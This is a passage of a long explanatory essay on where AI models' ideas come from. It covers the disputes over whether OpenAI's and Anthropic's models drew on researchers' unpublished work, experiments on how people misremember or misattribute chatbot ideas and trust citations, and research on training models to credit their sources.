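On 8 September OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identified data has had names and other identifying details removed. The next evening OpenAI gave The New York Times a stronger statement, which Smithsonian Magazine quotes.

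| | 8 September | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
| Which data | De-identified data from their use of OpenAI's products | Codex prompts |
| Period | No limit | The last two months |
| OpenAI's position | Unlikely to have helped its models, but possible | Could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training" |

The second statement covers less than the first, so the two don't contradict each other. It covers two months from about 9 July, including the August breakthrough, which was probably the most valuable material. It leaves out most of the year's earlier work, anything Alpöge typed into his own account, and any use of OpenAI's products other than Codex. It is also unclear whether "prompts" includes draft files that Codex opened. A reader who remembers only the word "impossible" will think OpenAI ruled out more than it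 did.

The dates alone don't rule out that the model used the August drafts. OpenAI started training the model 13 days after the breakthrough, and during the effort it switched its agents to a version that had been trained further. The second statement therefore depends on records of what each version was trained on.

OpenAI later said an investigation had confirmed its position. According to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises a Science article of 20 October, OpenAI concluded that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. This seems to extend the denial to Alpöge, but it covers only "recent" activity, not the earlier months. OpenAI was also investigating itself, and Research POP considers the central allegation unresolved.

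Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

### Four routes for an idea

An idea can travel from one team to another in several ways, and a denial of one doesn't cover the others.

| Route | What the second team gets | In the Navier–Stokes case |
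|---|---|---|
| Direct access to chats | The drafts themselves | OpenAI denies it |
| Training on chats | Whatever the model learned from the drafts | OpenAI denies it for recent Codex use |
| Rumour | News that a problem is solvable, perhaps with a hint about how | OpenAI confirms hearing a rumour |
| Shared published source | A method that anyone could read | Both teams used an approach already in print |

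Research POP describes how a company could gain direct access to unpublished ideas without reading anyone's draft, by analysing conversations in bulk to learn which problems researchers are close to solving. A few specialists who keep asking about an unusual problem would stand out even without their names. Science raised this as a possibility, without evidence that it happened in either dispute.

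A model can learn an idea in training and pass it on without any of the developer's employees knowing. If the model had learned a step from the drafts, it could have reproduced that step, and OpenAI's researchers could still truthfully say they had never seen the drafts.

The rumour influenced at least the timing of OpenAI's result, because OpenAI says it prompted the effort. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could too. News that a problem is solvable makes it much more sensible to spend "millions of dollars" on it, the figure OpenAI's executives gave.

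But a rumour can be vague or detailed. OpenAI says it tried every open Millennium problem and concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved a version of the Euler problem, which is consistent with having heard a vague rumour. A rumour that included the pair's method would have helped far more, and OpenAI's prompts might show whether anyone passed that method to the agents. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts.

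### How two proofs can be similar without a leak

The approach that both teams used for blow-up with a force is easiest to see in the equation itself:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations. The fluid must also keep a constant density.

Usually a mathematician chooses the force f and tries to find the flow u. But she can work backwards by designing a flow that blows up, putting it into the left side of the equation and calling the result f. This is easy if the force can blow up too. To solve the prize problem, f has to stay smooth even as u grows without limit, so the enormous terms on the left must cancel almost exactly.

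Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed this approach. They had produced blow-ups with forces that were not fully smooth, so making the force smooth was an obvious next goal for anyone who read their papers. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge started from this work, and he thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for it. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web, so they could have started from the same papers.

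The official prize problem comes in four versions, which OpenAI gave to separate groups of agents. Versions A and B require a proof that the fluid always stays smooth, while C and D require a blow-up and allow a smooth outside force. An agent working on C or D would therefore learn from the problem itself that it could use such a force.

Published work had also made a blow-up seem more likely. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had one. Opinion began to change with a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo about the Euler equations in a spinning cylinder.

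OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Scientific American reports that the difference is clearer for the Euler problem than for the Navier–Stokes problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI's Euler result is also stronger than the pair's because it needs no outside force. The pair's drafts could not have supplied that complete result, and the pair had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem either. If anything leaked, it was part of a method whose basic idea had already been published.

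Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit whichever route the idea took. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers" but does not name them.

### An enzyme system that others were studying

The other dispute began with Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026. CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, first attracted attention as an unusual repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. Anthropic wrote that Claude had found a system with similar repeats "with only high-level direction from our scientists", and that nobody yet knew what the system did.

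About 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports. The system Anthropic announced contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with the repeats nearby.

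A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying related enzymes since 2022. The team had used Claude for research tasks and had shared unpublished material with it, 张 (2026) reports in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*. The Irish Times (2026), in an article reprinted from The New York Times, reports that Mestre said the finding matched his team's work, including the repeats near the enzyme. But he could not tell whether his team's work had influenced Claude's finding, and he had no evidence that Anthropic had used it. CNN reported in October that he thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

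Anthropic replied that it had not known of any research describing the same finding and that Claude's distinct contribution was recognising that the enzymes belonged to a larger system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

This denial is broader than OpenAI's because it has no time limit and covers both training and direct access. It still needs checking against what Anthropic did. Research POP points out that a ban on training may allow other uses of the data and can have exceptions for user feedback or safety reviews.

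Similarity is even weaker evidence here than in mathematics. Two teams that search DNA for reverse transcriptases next to repeats will find the same genes because those genes are in the DNA. But someone could have borrowed the decision to look for that combination. The agents' instructions and their reasons for reducing 3,500 candidates to 20 would show whether a person had steered them towards that combination.

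Anthropic did nothing wrong by omitting unpublished work it didn't know about. Once Mestre came forward, the company could acknowledge his team's earlier research without conceding that Claude had used it.

### Nearly the same proof on the same day

In July 2026 two groups produced almost the same proof about unclonable encryption, and neither accused the other of taking it. Unclonable encryption hides a message in quantum particles so that a thief can't split it into two readable copies, even if both recipients later learn the key.

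In the new scheme, the key assigns one of four labels to each of n quantum bits. Three of the labels stand for different measurements and the fourth means "ignore this one". Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and the product of the results reveals whether the message was 0 or 1. The chance that both recipients read the message correctly is at most

1/2 + 1/2 × √(2^n ÷ (4^n − 1))

They can always get 1/2 by guessing. With 20 quantum bits, the limit is only about 50.05 percent.

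*AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (Hall, 2026) describes how this happened. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had heard the same open question at a talk in Berkeley that month. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan checked its progress every two hours and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth ran it through a UCLA system that helps models develop and criticise possible solutions. The groups submitted their papers three hours apart.

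In *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, Ragavan (2026) calls the other group's construction and proof "essentially identical" to his. The only substantive difference was the proof of one lemma. The three researchers later combined their work in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which gives both proofs of the lemma and explains how they used AI.

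Both groups had the same question, the same model and the same published background. The new scheme expands the set of measurements used in an earlier scheme by Botteron and colleagues. Another group, which included Botteron, was independently studying a family of schemes that contains the new one. OpenAI had already released the model, so neither group's conversations that month are likely to have helped train it.

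The shared model may also matter for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work in Codex relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's newer model may have learned from much the same public text. The two models might therefore produce similar arguments without any leak. But models don't always do so, as Alpöge found when he compared Claude Fable's arguments with Astra's.

### Why similarity and timing are not enough

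Similarity is strong evidence of a leak only if it would be much less likely without one. Suppose two proofs have a 90 percent chance of sharing a general method if a model trained on the private drafts, and a 60 percent chance if it used only the published papers. Finding the shared method then multiplies the odds of a leak by 1.5. If a mistake found only in the drafts had a 20 percent chance of reappearing after a leak and a 0.1 percent chance otherwise, finding it would multiply the odds by 200.

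These numbers are invented, but they show why an investigator should look for odd details, such as an unusual constant or a private name for a quantity. Finding none wouldn't show that the model didn't use the work, since a model can restate an idea in entirely new terms, as happened with the "resonance graph".

Coincidences in timing will also become common as models solve more problems. OpenAI's October manuscripts covered 372 results. If researchers had been privately using OpenAI's tools on 5 percent of those problems, about 19 of the results would coincide with somebody's drafts even if nothing leaked. Those researchers would come forward, and the public would hear only about the matches. 张 reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, expects scientists to find repeatedly that AI has reached their results first. He thinks AI can do this using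 published human knowledge, without private data.

### What would settle a case

| Evidence | What it could show | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated training records | The training data was complete before the drafts existed | Low, if the developer kept them | Less useful if the dates overlap |
| Access logs and prompts | Whether anyone opened the chats, and what hints the agents got | Low to moderate | Miss spoken conversations |
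| Data lineage | Whether anything derived from the drafts entered training | High, and needs building in advance | Removing names can break the trail |
| Retraining without the drafts | Whether the drafts made a difference | Very high | Needs many runs |
| Independent audit | Whether the developer's records support its account | Moderate to high | Exposes trade secrets and private chats |

Dated training records are the best place to start. They have to cover any earlier models whose output the developer used as training data, because an idea could pass from one model to the next. In the Navier–Stokes case, they would have to cover every model version the agents used up to 5 September.

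If the dates overlap, the developer needs data lineage, a record of where each piece of training data came from and how it was changed. De-identification makes this harder, because removing a user's name also removes the simplest way to find her data. This may be why OpenAI was so cautious in its first statement. Researchers could give an auditor their drafts to compare with the training data, but a text search would miss ideas that had been reworded.

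Checking one person's account isn't enough either, because a co-author may have pasted in the same draft, or a reviewer may have uploaded a confidential grant application. 张 reports that the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, forbids reviewers to upload applications.

Retraining the model without the drafts is the only direct test of their influence, but it is hardly practical for a leading model. Agents behave partly at random, so one failure by the retrained model would prove little. Ten attempts with each version of the model, at an assumed $2 million per attempt, would cost $40 million, not counting the retraining. Influence functions cost less, but they are too unreliable to decide a dispute like this. A better compromise is to give the same prompts to a saved version of the model from before the drafts existed. If it finds the proof, the drafts weren't necessary, but if it fails,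 that may just be because it is a weaker model.

An independent auditor could examine all these records without publishing them and answer a few agreed questions. Did data from these accounts, or copies of these drafts, enter any version of the model that the agents used? Did anyone at the company open the chats? The auditor would need experts in the field and could not work for a competitor, which would rule out Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic. The Navier–Stokes rumour would still be hard to investigate, because people may have passed it on in conversation.

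Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, asks whether anyone can prove where a closed model's ideas came from. For a whole mathematical proof, probably no one can. But a developer with good records can show that particular drafts never entered a particular model's training data, and an auditor can confirm it. Developers should make this narrower claim instead of saying "our model did not use your work".

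Some scientists are taking precautions without waiting for better evidence. Sandra Laurentino, an epigeneticist in Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, and she gives her variables generic names first. The AI researcher David Krueger warns that even opting out of training may not keep information safe. Research POP suggests that scientists keep their own records of their AI use, outside the provider's platform. A dated record can show when a scientist had an idea, which is often enough to support a claim to credit, though it can't show how a company reached the same idea.

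## How do users misread where an AI's ideas came from?

Few people will ever see a developer's training records, so when a model suggests the clustering method, the chatbot owner has to judge for herself whose idea it is. She may think the model invented it, and a few weeks later she may remember it as her own idea. If the answer links to a tutorial, she may assume the model got the method there. Experiments show fairly clearly that people mistake a chatbot's ideas for their own. The evidence is less direct on whom people credit with an invention and what they infer from a link.

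### Taking the model for the inventor

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500, after an initial estimate of $10,000. A press release about it included the words "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". According to MIT Sloan, many people had contributed to the portrait, including machine learning researchers, but all the money went to the art collective that selected, printed and marketed it.

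Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, studied how people think credit and responsibility for such art should be divided. People who saw the AI as more human-like allocated responsibility differently from those who didn't, and the researchers could change how human-like it seemed by describing it differently. So a title like Anthropic's "Claude discovers a novel enzyme system" may influence whom readers credit, although the study didn't test scientific claims.

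People don't necessarily give AI too much credit generally. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) reviews research in which people assigned credit according to the type and amount of the AI's contribution and how much initiative it took. A similar review in *Who Shaped What?* (2026) found that people also consider originality, effort and control when they decide who owns a work. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) reports that writers are far less likely to credit an AI than a human collaborator.

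These studies mostly examine how to divide credit between a user and an AI, which leaves out Lin, Trivedi and Sun. A participant could divide credit for their clustering method fairly between the chatbot owner and the model and still give the inventors none.

Researchers could easily test this directly. They could show two groups the same explanation of the method, name Lin, Trivedi and Sun in only one version, and ask everyone who came up with the method and how original the model was. I expect the names would make a big difference, but there seems to be no published experiment like this, so it is unclear how much less original the model would seem if it credited them.

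### Remembering a chatbot's idea as one's own

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people in the US and UK for solutions to problems such as plastic pollution in the oceans. Participants gave five ideas, each a few words long, for each of eight problems. For half the problems they had to take the ideas from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini, and for the other half they worked alone. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot's help half the time.

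About a week later, participants saw their own 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each solution they remembered working on, they had to choose whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers.

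| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7 | 79.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3 | 89.2 |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written it up, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. At that rate, someone who writes up ten of a chatbot's ideas will credit it with fewer than four of them a week later. Zindulka and colleagues describe this as a 95 percent fall in the odds of a correct answer, compared with working alone throughout. (That is the same result in other units, and it doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 95 percent.)

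Many teachers would probably prefer students to use AI for brainstorming, since the students still write every word themselves. But if a university allows this and then asks students to declare their AI use from memory, it should expect many false declarations from honest students.

People may have done worse than chance because in the second session they saw the sentence but not the original idea. Someone who remembered writing the sentence may have inferred that the idea was hers too. The same inference would explain the opposite mistake, in which participants credited the chatbot with their own ideas because it had helped with the wording. Part of the result comes from what the researchers showed people, but real users are in much the same position because they usually reread a finished document and not the conversation behind it.

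Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates memory from guessing. They estimate that participants who recognised a solution remembered the source of the idea 39 percent of the time and the source of the sentence 62 percent of the time. When participants had forgotten the source, they tended to guess that ideas were their own and that sentences were the AI's. The researchers think this is because an idea feels like one's own thinking, while a fluent sentence seems like something a chatbot would write.

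Asking people whether they are sure wouldn't help much. For the chatbot ideas they had written up themselves, participants rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, only five points lower than when they had worked alone, and that confidence barely predicted whether an answer was right.

One serious limitation of the experiment as evidence about credit is that the chatbot's ideas included "Promote eco-friendly materials", which nobody owns and many participants could have thought of without help. A distinctive method like clustering might be easier to remember as someone else's. One participant reported that interesting ideas were easier to remember, but the researchers didn't test this. They also used a single delay of about a week, and participants had nothing at stake if they got the source wrong.

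Zindulka and colleagues' result also isn't comparable with the 3 to 9 percent of ideas that people wrongly claimed as their own in Brown and Murphy's experiments on cryptomnesia. Brown and Murphy's participants had to recall their own answers, while Zindulka and colleagues' participants had to choose between two sources for every solution they recognised.

People confused outside information with their own knowledge before chatbots existed. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that searching the internet for explanations led people to rate their own knowledge higher, even on unrelated topics. Zindulka and colleagues cite research on programmers who often treated copied code as their own. Zindulka's team suspects that chatbots make the problem worse, because web searchers can later remember the particular sites they visited, whereas a chatbot delivers everything in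 the same window and style.

This matters even if the model was honest. Suppose it tells the chatbot owner, "I don't know where this comes from, so search before calling it new." If she later remembers the method as her own, she has no reason to connect it with the warning, so the warning needs to be in her notes, next to the idea.

### Signing text that an AI wrote

People also leave out the AI when they know it did the work. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to publish four postcards from New York on a website. Participants wrote one themselves. For the others, they edited a draft by GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 texts, or received a finished text. They generally felt that the three AI-generated postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. But when they filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI on each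 of these postcards.

In a second study, 96 people received two finished postcards and chose the authors from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and their own name. The researchers said an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, but GPT-3 had written both. This time 74 percent credited the AI, and 82 percent credited the supposed human.

Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the human significantly more often, but the printed test result can't be right. They name McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who credited only the human with the number who credited only the AI. These numbers differ by eight, so the test statistic can't be higher than 8, but they report 31.92. The gap between 74 and 82 percent may be real or due to chance.

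The gap between the two studies is much larger. Among people who had received a finished AI text, 23 percent credited the AI in the study with a blank author field, compared with 74 percent in the study with a menu. The studies differed in other ways too, so the menu may not account for the whole gap, but it probably contributed. People take a blank author field to call for a person's name, and a menu reminds them that "AI" is an acceptable answer.

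Some participants had a reasonable argument for leaving the AI out, with one comparing it to other software by saying "we don't mark that we used Word". A language model has no career that depends on its reputation, so leaving it out doesn't harm it. Unlike Word, however, it can pass on other people's ideas. Disclosing the AI wouldn't credit those people, but it would at least warn a careful reader that the user may not know where an idea came from.

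### Trusting an answer because it has citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer, or five per answer. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the links with random ones from other participants' questions.

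Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, to about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence is weak. The only direct comparison they report between random citations and no citations is for answers whose citations people had checked, and they found no significant difference there. Their main analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave around ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

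GPT-4 hadn't used any of the relevant citations to write its answers. The researchers sent each finished answer to a search engine and attached the top results, so every citation was post-rationalised. People still trusted these answers more, and nothing on the screen showed that the links had been added afterwards.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults. They collected Google's AI answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, and changed the presentation but not the wording. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend.

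For some answers, Li and Aral replaced one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust was 0.02 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. But participants would normally have had to click on that one link to notice the problem. People with reference links made only about 0.3 more clicks per page than people without them, so most probably never opened the bad link. The result is better evidence that people don't check citations than that they don't care about them.

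Both effects on trust are small, and neither study asked people where they thought the model had got its answer. A link can make readers trust an answer more without making them think the model got it from that page. Many readers probably do think so, since a footnote in a book usually points to something the author has read. To measure how often they are wrong, researchers would have to ask, "Did the system use this page to write its answer?" and compare the replies with the results of a leave-one-out test.

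### How rarely people open the links

The best data on everyday behaviour come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88 percent of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary.

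Pew found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent without one. The summary may not have caused all of this difference, because Google showed summaries more often for questions and long searches, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Pew also reran the searches in April and recorded at most three links from each summary, so it could have missed some clicks on other summary links. Even if the true rate of clicks on those links were several times higher than Pew recorded, opening a source from a summary would still be unusual.

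People in Ding and colleagues' experiment looked at citations more often, perhaps because they were rating each answer. They moved the mouse over a citation in 9.8 percent of the answers that had one, and about 42 percent of participants did so at least once. This showed them only the web address, which might be enough to spot an unrelated site but not to check a claim. Participants trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations, but this may be because they checked the answers they already doubted. Those who had looked at a random citation didn't trust the chatbot any less afterwards.

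Readers often have no need to open a link, as when they want a shop's opening hours, but they miss the inventor's name if it appears only on the linked page. Suppose an AI summary explains the clustering method and links to a tutorial that credits Lin, Trivedi and Sun. At the rate Pew found, no more than about ten in a thousand readers would open the tutorial and have a chance to see those names. A model could avoid this by naming the inventors in its answer.

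### Which changes to the interface help?

Researchers have tested few changes that could correct these mistakes, and most of the tests measured trust or disclosure.

| Change | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An author menu that lists "AI", instead of a blank field | Draxler and colleagues | 74 percent credited the AI, compared with 23 percent in an earlier study |
| Using the chatbot for both idea and sentence, instead of the idea alone | Zindulka and colleagues | 79 percent correct about the idea, compared with 38 percent |
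| Five citations instead of one | Ding and colleagues | No detectable change in trust, but more people checked a citation |
| Colours that mark certain and uncertain claims | Li and Aral | Trust fell by 0.16 points |
| An explanation of how AI search works | Li and Aral | No detectable change in trust on average |

Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an interface could keep the AI's role consistent, for example by generating ideas in one window and editing text in another. They haven't tested whether this helps people remember the source. Letting the chatbot write the sentence as well would be a strange remedy, because people would remember better only by doing less of the work.

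Li and Aral's colour coding comes closest to testing the effect of showing uncertainty. They marked statements green if Google had found similar content, and orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust fell even when some marks were green, and it fell by a further 0.34 points when all of them were orange. People also spent about five seconds less on each answer.

Participants may have been right to trust the answers less, since the researchers marked claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the results don't show whether they doubted the right statements. This group also had no links, so they couldn't easily have checked the claims they doubted.

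A company that designed its interface only to maximise trust would add links and remove warnings. This incentive is unfortunate because an answer with a loosely related citation may look more reliable than one with a note that the idea's source is unknown.

A warning about origin needn't reduce trust in the idea, though. The model could write, "This method works well, but I don't know who came up with it." A reader who understood this would still use the method and would doubt only that it was new. We don't know whether most readers would separate these two judgments. Researchers could find out by asking readers to rate separately how well the method works and how likely it is to be new.

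Quoting the source next to the claim would help the many readers who never open a link, because they would immediately notice a quotation from an unrelated page. Like any supporting citation, a quotation can't show that the model used the source, but it could give proper credit if the passage names the inventor.

A label could also separate what the model looked up from what it remembered. The system's log can show that it fetched a page, which justifies "I found this page while answering", but not that the page influenced the answer. A label such as "from this source" could therefore give readers more confidence than the developer can justify. I know of no published test of whether quotations or labels like these correct readers' beliefs about where ideas came from.

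Other tools record who did what. HaLLMark stores a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Roop, the tool in *Who Shaped What?*, connects each exchange with an AI to the part of an image it affected. Such records don't depend on memory, so they should help with mistakes like those Zindulka and colleagues found. But they can miss influence that isn't visible in the text or image. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) criticises methods that trace only the finished work, because an AI can also shape the user's goals. The chatbot owner might have started with a vague worry about wrong answers and adopted the goal of measuring disagreement only because the model proposed it.

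Even a complete record of her conversation would show only that the model suggested clustering, not who invented the method, unless the model had named the inventors or she had searched for them herself.

It is also unclear whether experts would make fewer of these mistakes. The experiments on memory, authorship and trust all recruited members of the public through Prolific, an online service. Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree and people outside the technology industry, while frequent users of AI were affected about as much as everyone else. But a degree or a job in technology doesn't make someone an expert on vaccines or gun control. Six of Zindulka and colleagues' participants said sources were easier to remember when they knew the topic. That is a reason to run the experiment with specialists, but not much evidence of how they would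 do.

Specialists may recognise a published idea that other people would take for new, but those who reviewed the "resonance graph" did not. In a better study, researchers would receive a mixture of their own ideas and a chatbot's, all in their field, including some that match obscure papers. A month later, they would say who had suggested each idea and, separately, whether they thought anyone had already published it.

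## Can models be trained to credit their sources?

Few readers open links, so Lin, Trivedi and Sun are most likely to get credit if the model names them in its answer. Researchers have trained models to cite documents they have just retrieved, to name the documents their memorised knowledge came from, and to report what influenced an answer. Training has helped with all three, but mostly in small models and with facts rather than ideas.

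### Citing retrieved documents

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early models trained to back up their answers with passages they had found. Both learned from human feedback, which is slow and expensive to collect. Newer projects mostly use reinforcement learning with an automated judge. The model attempts a task several times, the judge scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

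Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a research agent with 8 billion weights, first by having it imitate 16,000 examples from GPT-5. It then practised through reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions, searching the web and writing long answers, while another model marked each answer against criteria written for that question. Citations that supported their claims earned an extra reward. The original model with search tools scored 57.2 on a test of scientific literature questions that partly measures citation quality. The score rose to 72.3 after imitation and 88.3 after reinforcement learning.

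The citation reward may have contributed little to the gains. When Shao and colleagues split a training run in two and left this reward out of one branch, both branches performed about equally well. The researchers conclude that the question-specific criteria produced the gains.

Other developers have built citations into their rewards in different ways. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60 percent of the citation reward depends on a combined measure of precision and recall, and 40 percent on format. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents with marking criteria that take citations into account. However, the published comparison of its agents' long reports on DeepResearch Bench covered only comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, so it doesn't show whether their citations improved.

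A reward for support also gives the same score to a post-rationalised citation as to a faithful one. A model could write the whole answer from memory, search for pages that agree with it, and get full marks.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, come closer to rewarding credit itself. They took passages from computer science papers, removed one citation from each, and trained a model with 4 billion weights to find the paper the author had cited. The model had five actions per passage, such as searching an academic index or inspecting a paper. It earned 1 for choosing the author's source and 0 for anything else, even a different paper that supported the claim equally well.

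Training on only 350 passages raised the model's accuracy at identifying the right paper from 49.4 to 59.8 percent on 299 newer passages. The larger Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0 percent without this training. Most of the improvement came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results 68 percent of the time, up from 59 percent. When it did, the model recognised it 88 percent of the time, up from 84 percent. Accuracy also rose by 11 points on biomedical papers, although the model had trained only on computer science.

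The task is still much easier than crediting an idea in a new answer. A marker in each passage shows where the citation is missing, so the model doesn't have to determine whether one is needed. Choi and colleagues also kept only passages that, when used as a search query, returned the cited paper in the top 20 results. A description of the "resonance graph" might well have failed that filter, because it shares little vocabulary with the 2023 paper. Authors also don't always cite the originator. If an author cited a tutorial for the clustering method, training would reward the model for citing the same tutorial.

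### Rewarding a citation for its influence

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward influence instead of support. Their model writes a statement and cites sentences from the documents in its prompt. A program then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same statement if it had only the cited sentences, and if it had everything except those sentences:

reward = log p(statement, given only the cited sentences) − log p(statement, given everything else)

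The reward is high when the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the text is not.

For example, a research tool might recommend the clustering method after reading both the 2023 paper and a tutorial. If the log probability of its recommendation is −12 with only the relevant sentences from the paper, and −20 with everything except those sentences, citing the paper scores −12 − (−20) = 8. If the corresponding figures for the tutorial are −15 and −12, citing the tutorial scores −3. With these invented numbers, training would teach the tool to cite the paper rather than the tutorial, even though both support the recommendation.

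Chuang and colleagues generated ten possible citations for each of a model's statements and picked the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer that citation to its original one. This took 2,000 questions about long documents and no human labels, although the model had already learned to cite from another team's examples. Its average F1 score, which combines citation precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 77.9. The score reached 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten citations while answering. The model's answers were about as accurate as before.

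These scores come from GPT-4o, which judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. So the experiment shows that rewarding influence improves support, but not how much more faithful the citations became. The method may do little for claims the model makes from memory, because removing any source hardly changes the probability of the statement, so every possible citation earns a similar reward.

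### Naming the document behind memorised knowledge

Ordinary training doesn't link what a model learns to a source, but a developer can add the link. Khalifa and colleagues built 100,000 short documents from facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier. They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on the documents and their identifiers. Then they trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and to give the right identifier after each answer. Finally, they tested whether it could do the same for the other half.

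When the identifier appeared only at the end of a document, the model learned the facts but usually couldn't name their source. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole and not to the individual facts. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of source was right for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. But this made the training text about 80 percent longer, and the model became worse at predicting ordinary English. Putting the identifier at the end also worked reasonably well when they had the model recite the rest of the document before naming the identifier.

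Each fact appeared in only one document, so the model never had to choose between an original and its copies.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with fictional documents that the model could not have seen before. They used titles as identifiers. Repeating the title after each fact no longer helped much, probably because real documents express facts in many ways and spread them over several sentences. So Huang and colleagues developed a method called Active Indexing:

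1. A language model writes questions that name a document and ask about its contents, along with the answers. These teach the model being trained to go from a title to the facts.
2. A program groups related passages from different documents. A language model then writes a question that draws on several of them, and an answer that gives a title for each statement. These teach the opposite step, from a fact to its title.
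3. The model trains on the original documents and on this synthetic text, which is about seven times as long.
4. It then practises answering questions with citations. It can cite only titles that exist in the collection.

The table shows citation precision for a model with 7 billion weights, and for GPT-4.1, which had only a few examples in its prompt.

| Source of the questions | Title at the end of each passage | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
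|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

The comparison with GPT-4.1 is somewhat unfair, because it had no list of valid titles and a language model had made up some of the web page titles. Its result of zero on scientific papers is more informative, since its answers to the same questions scored 93 percent for accuracy. It could evidently explain much of the science but not identify which paper it came from.

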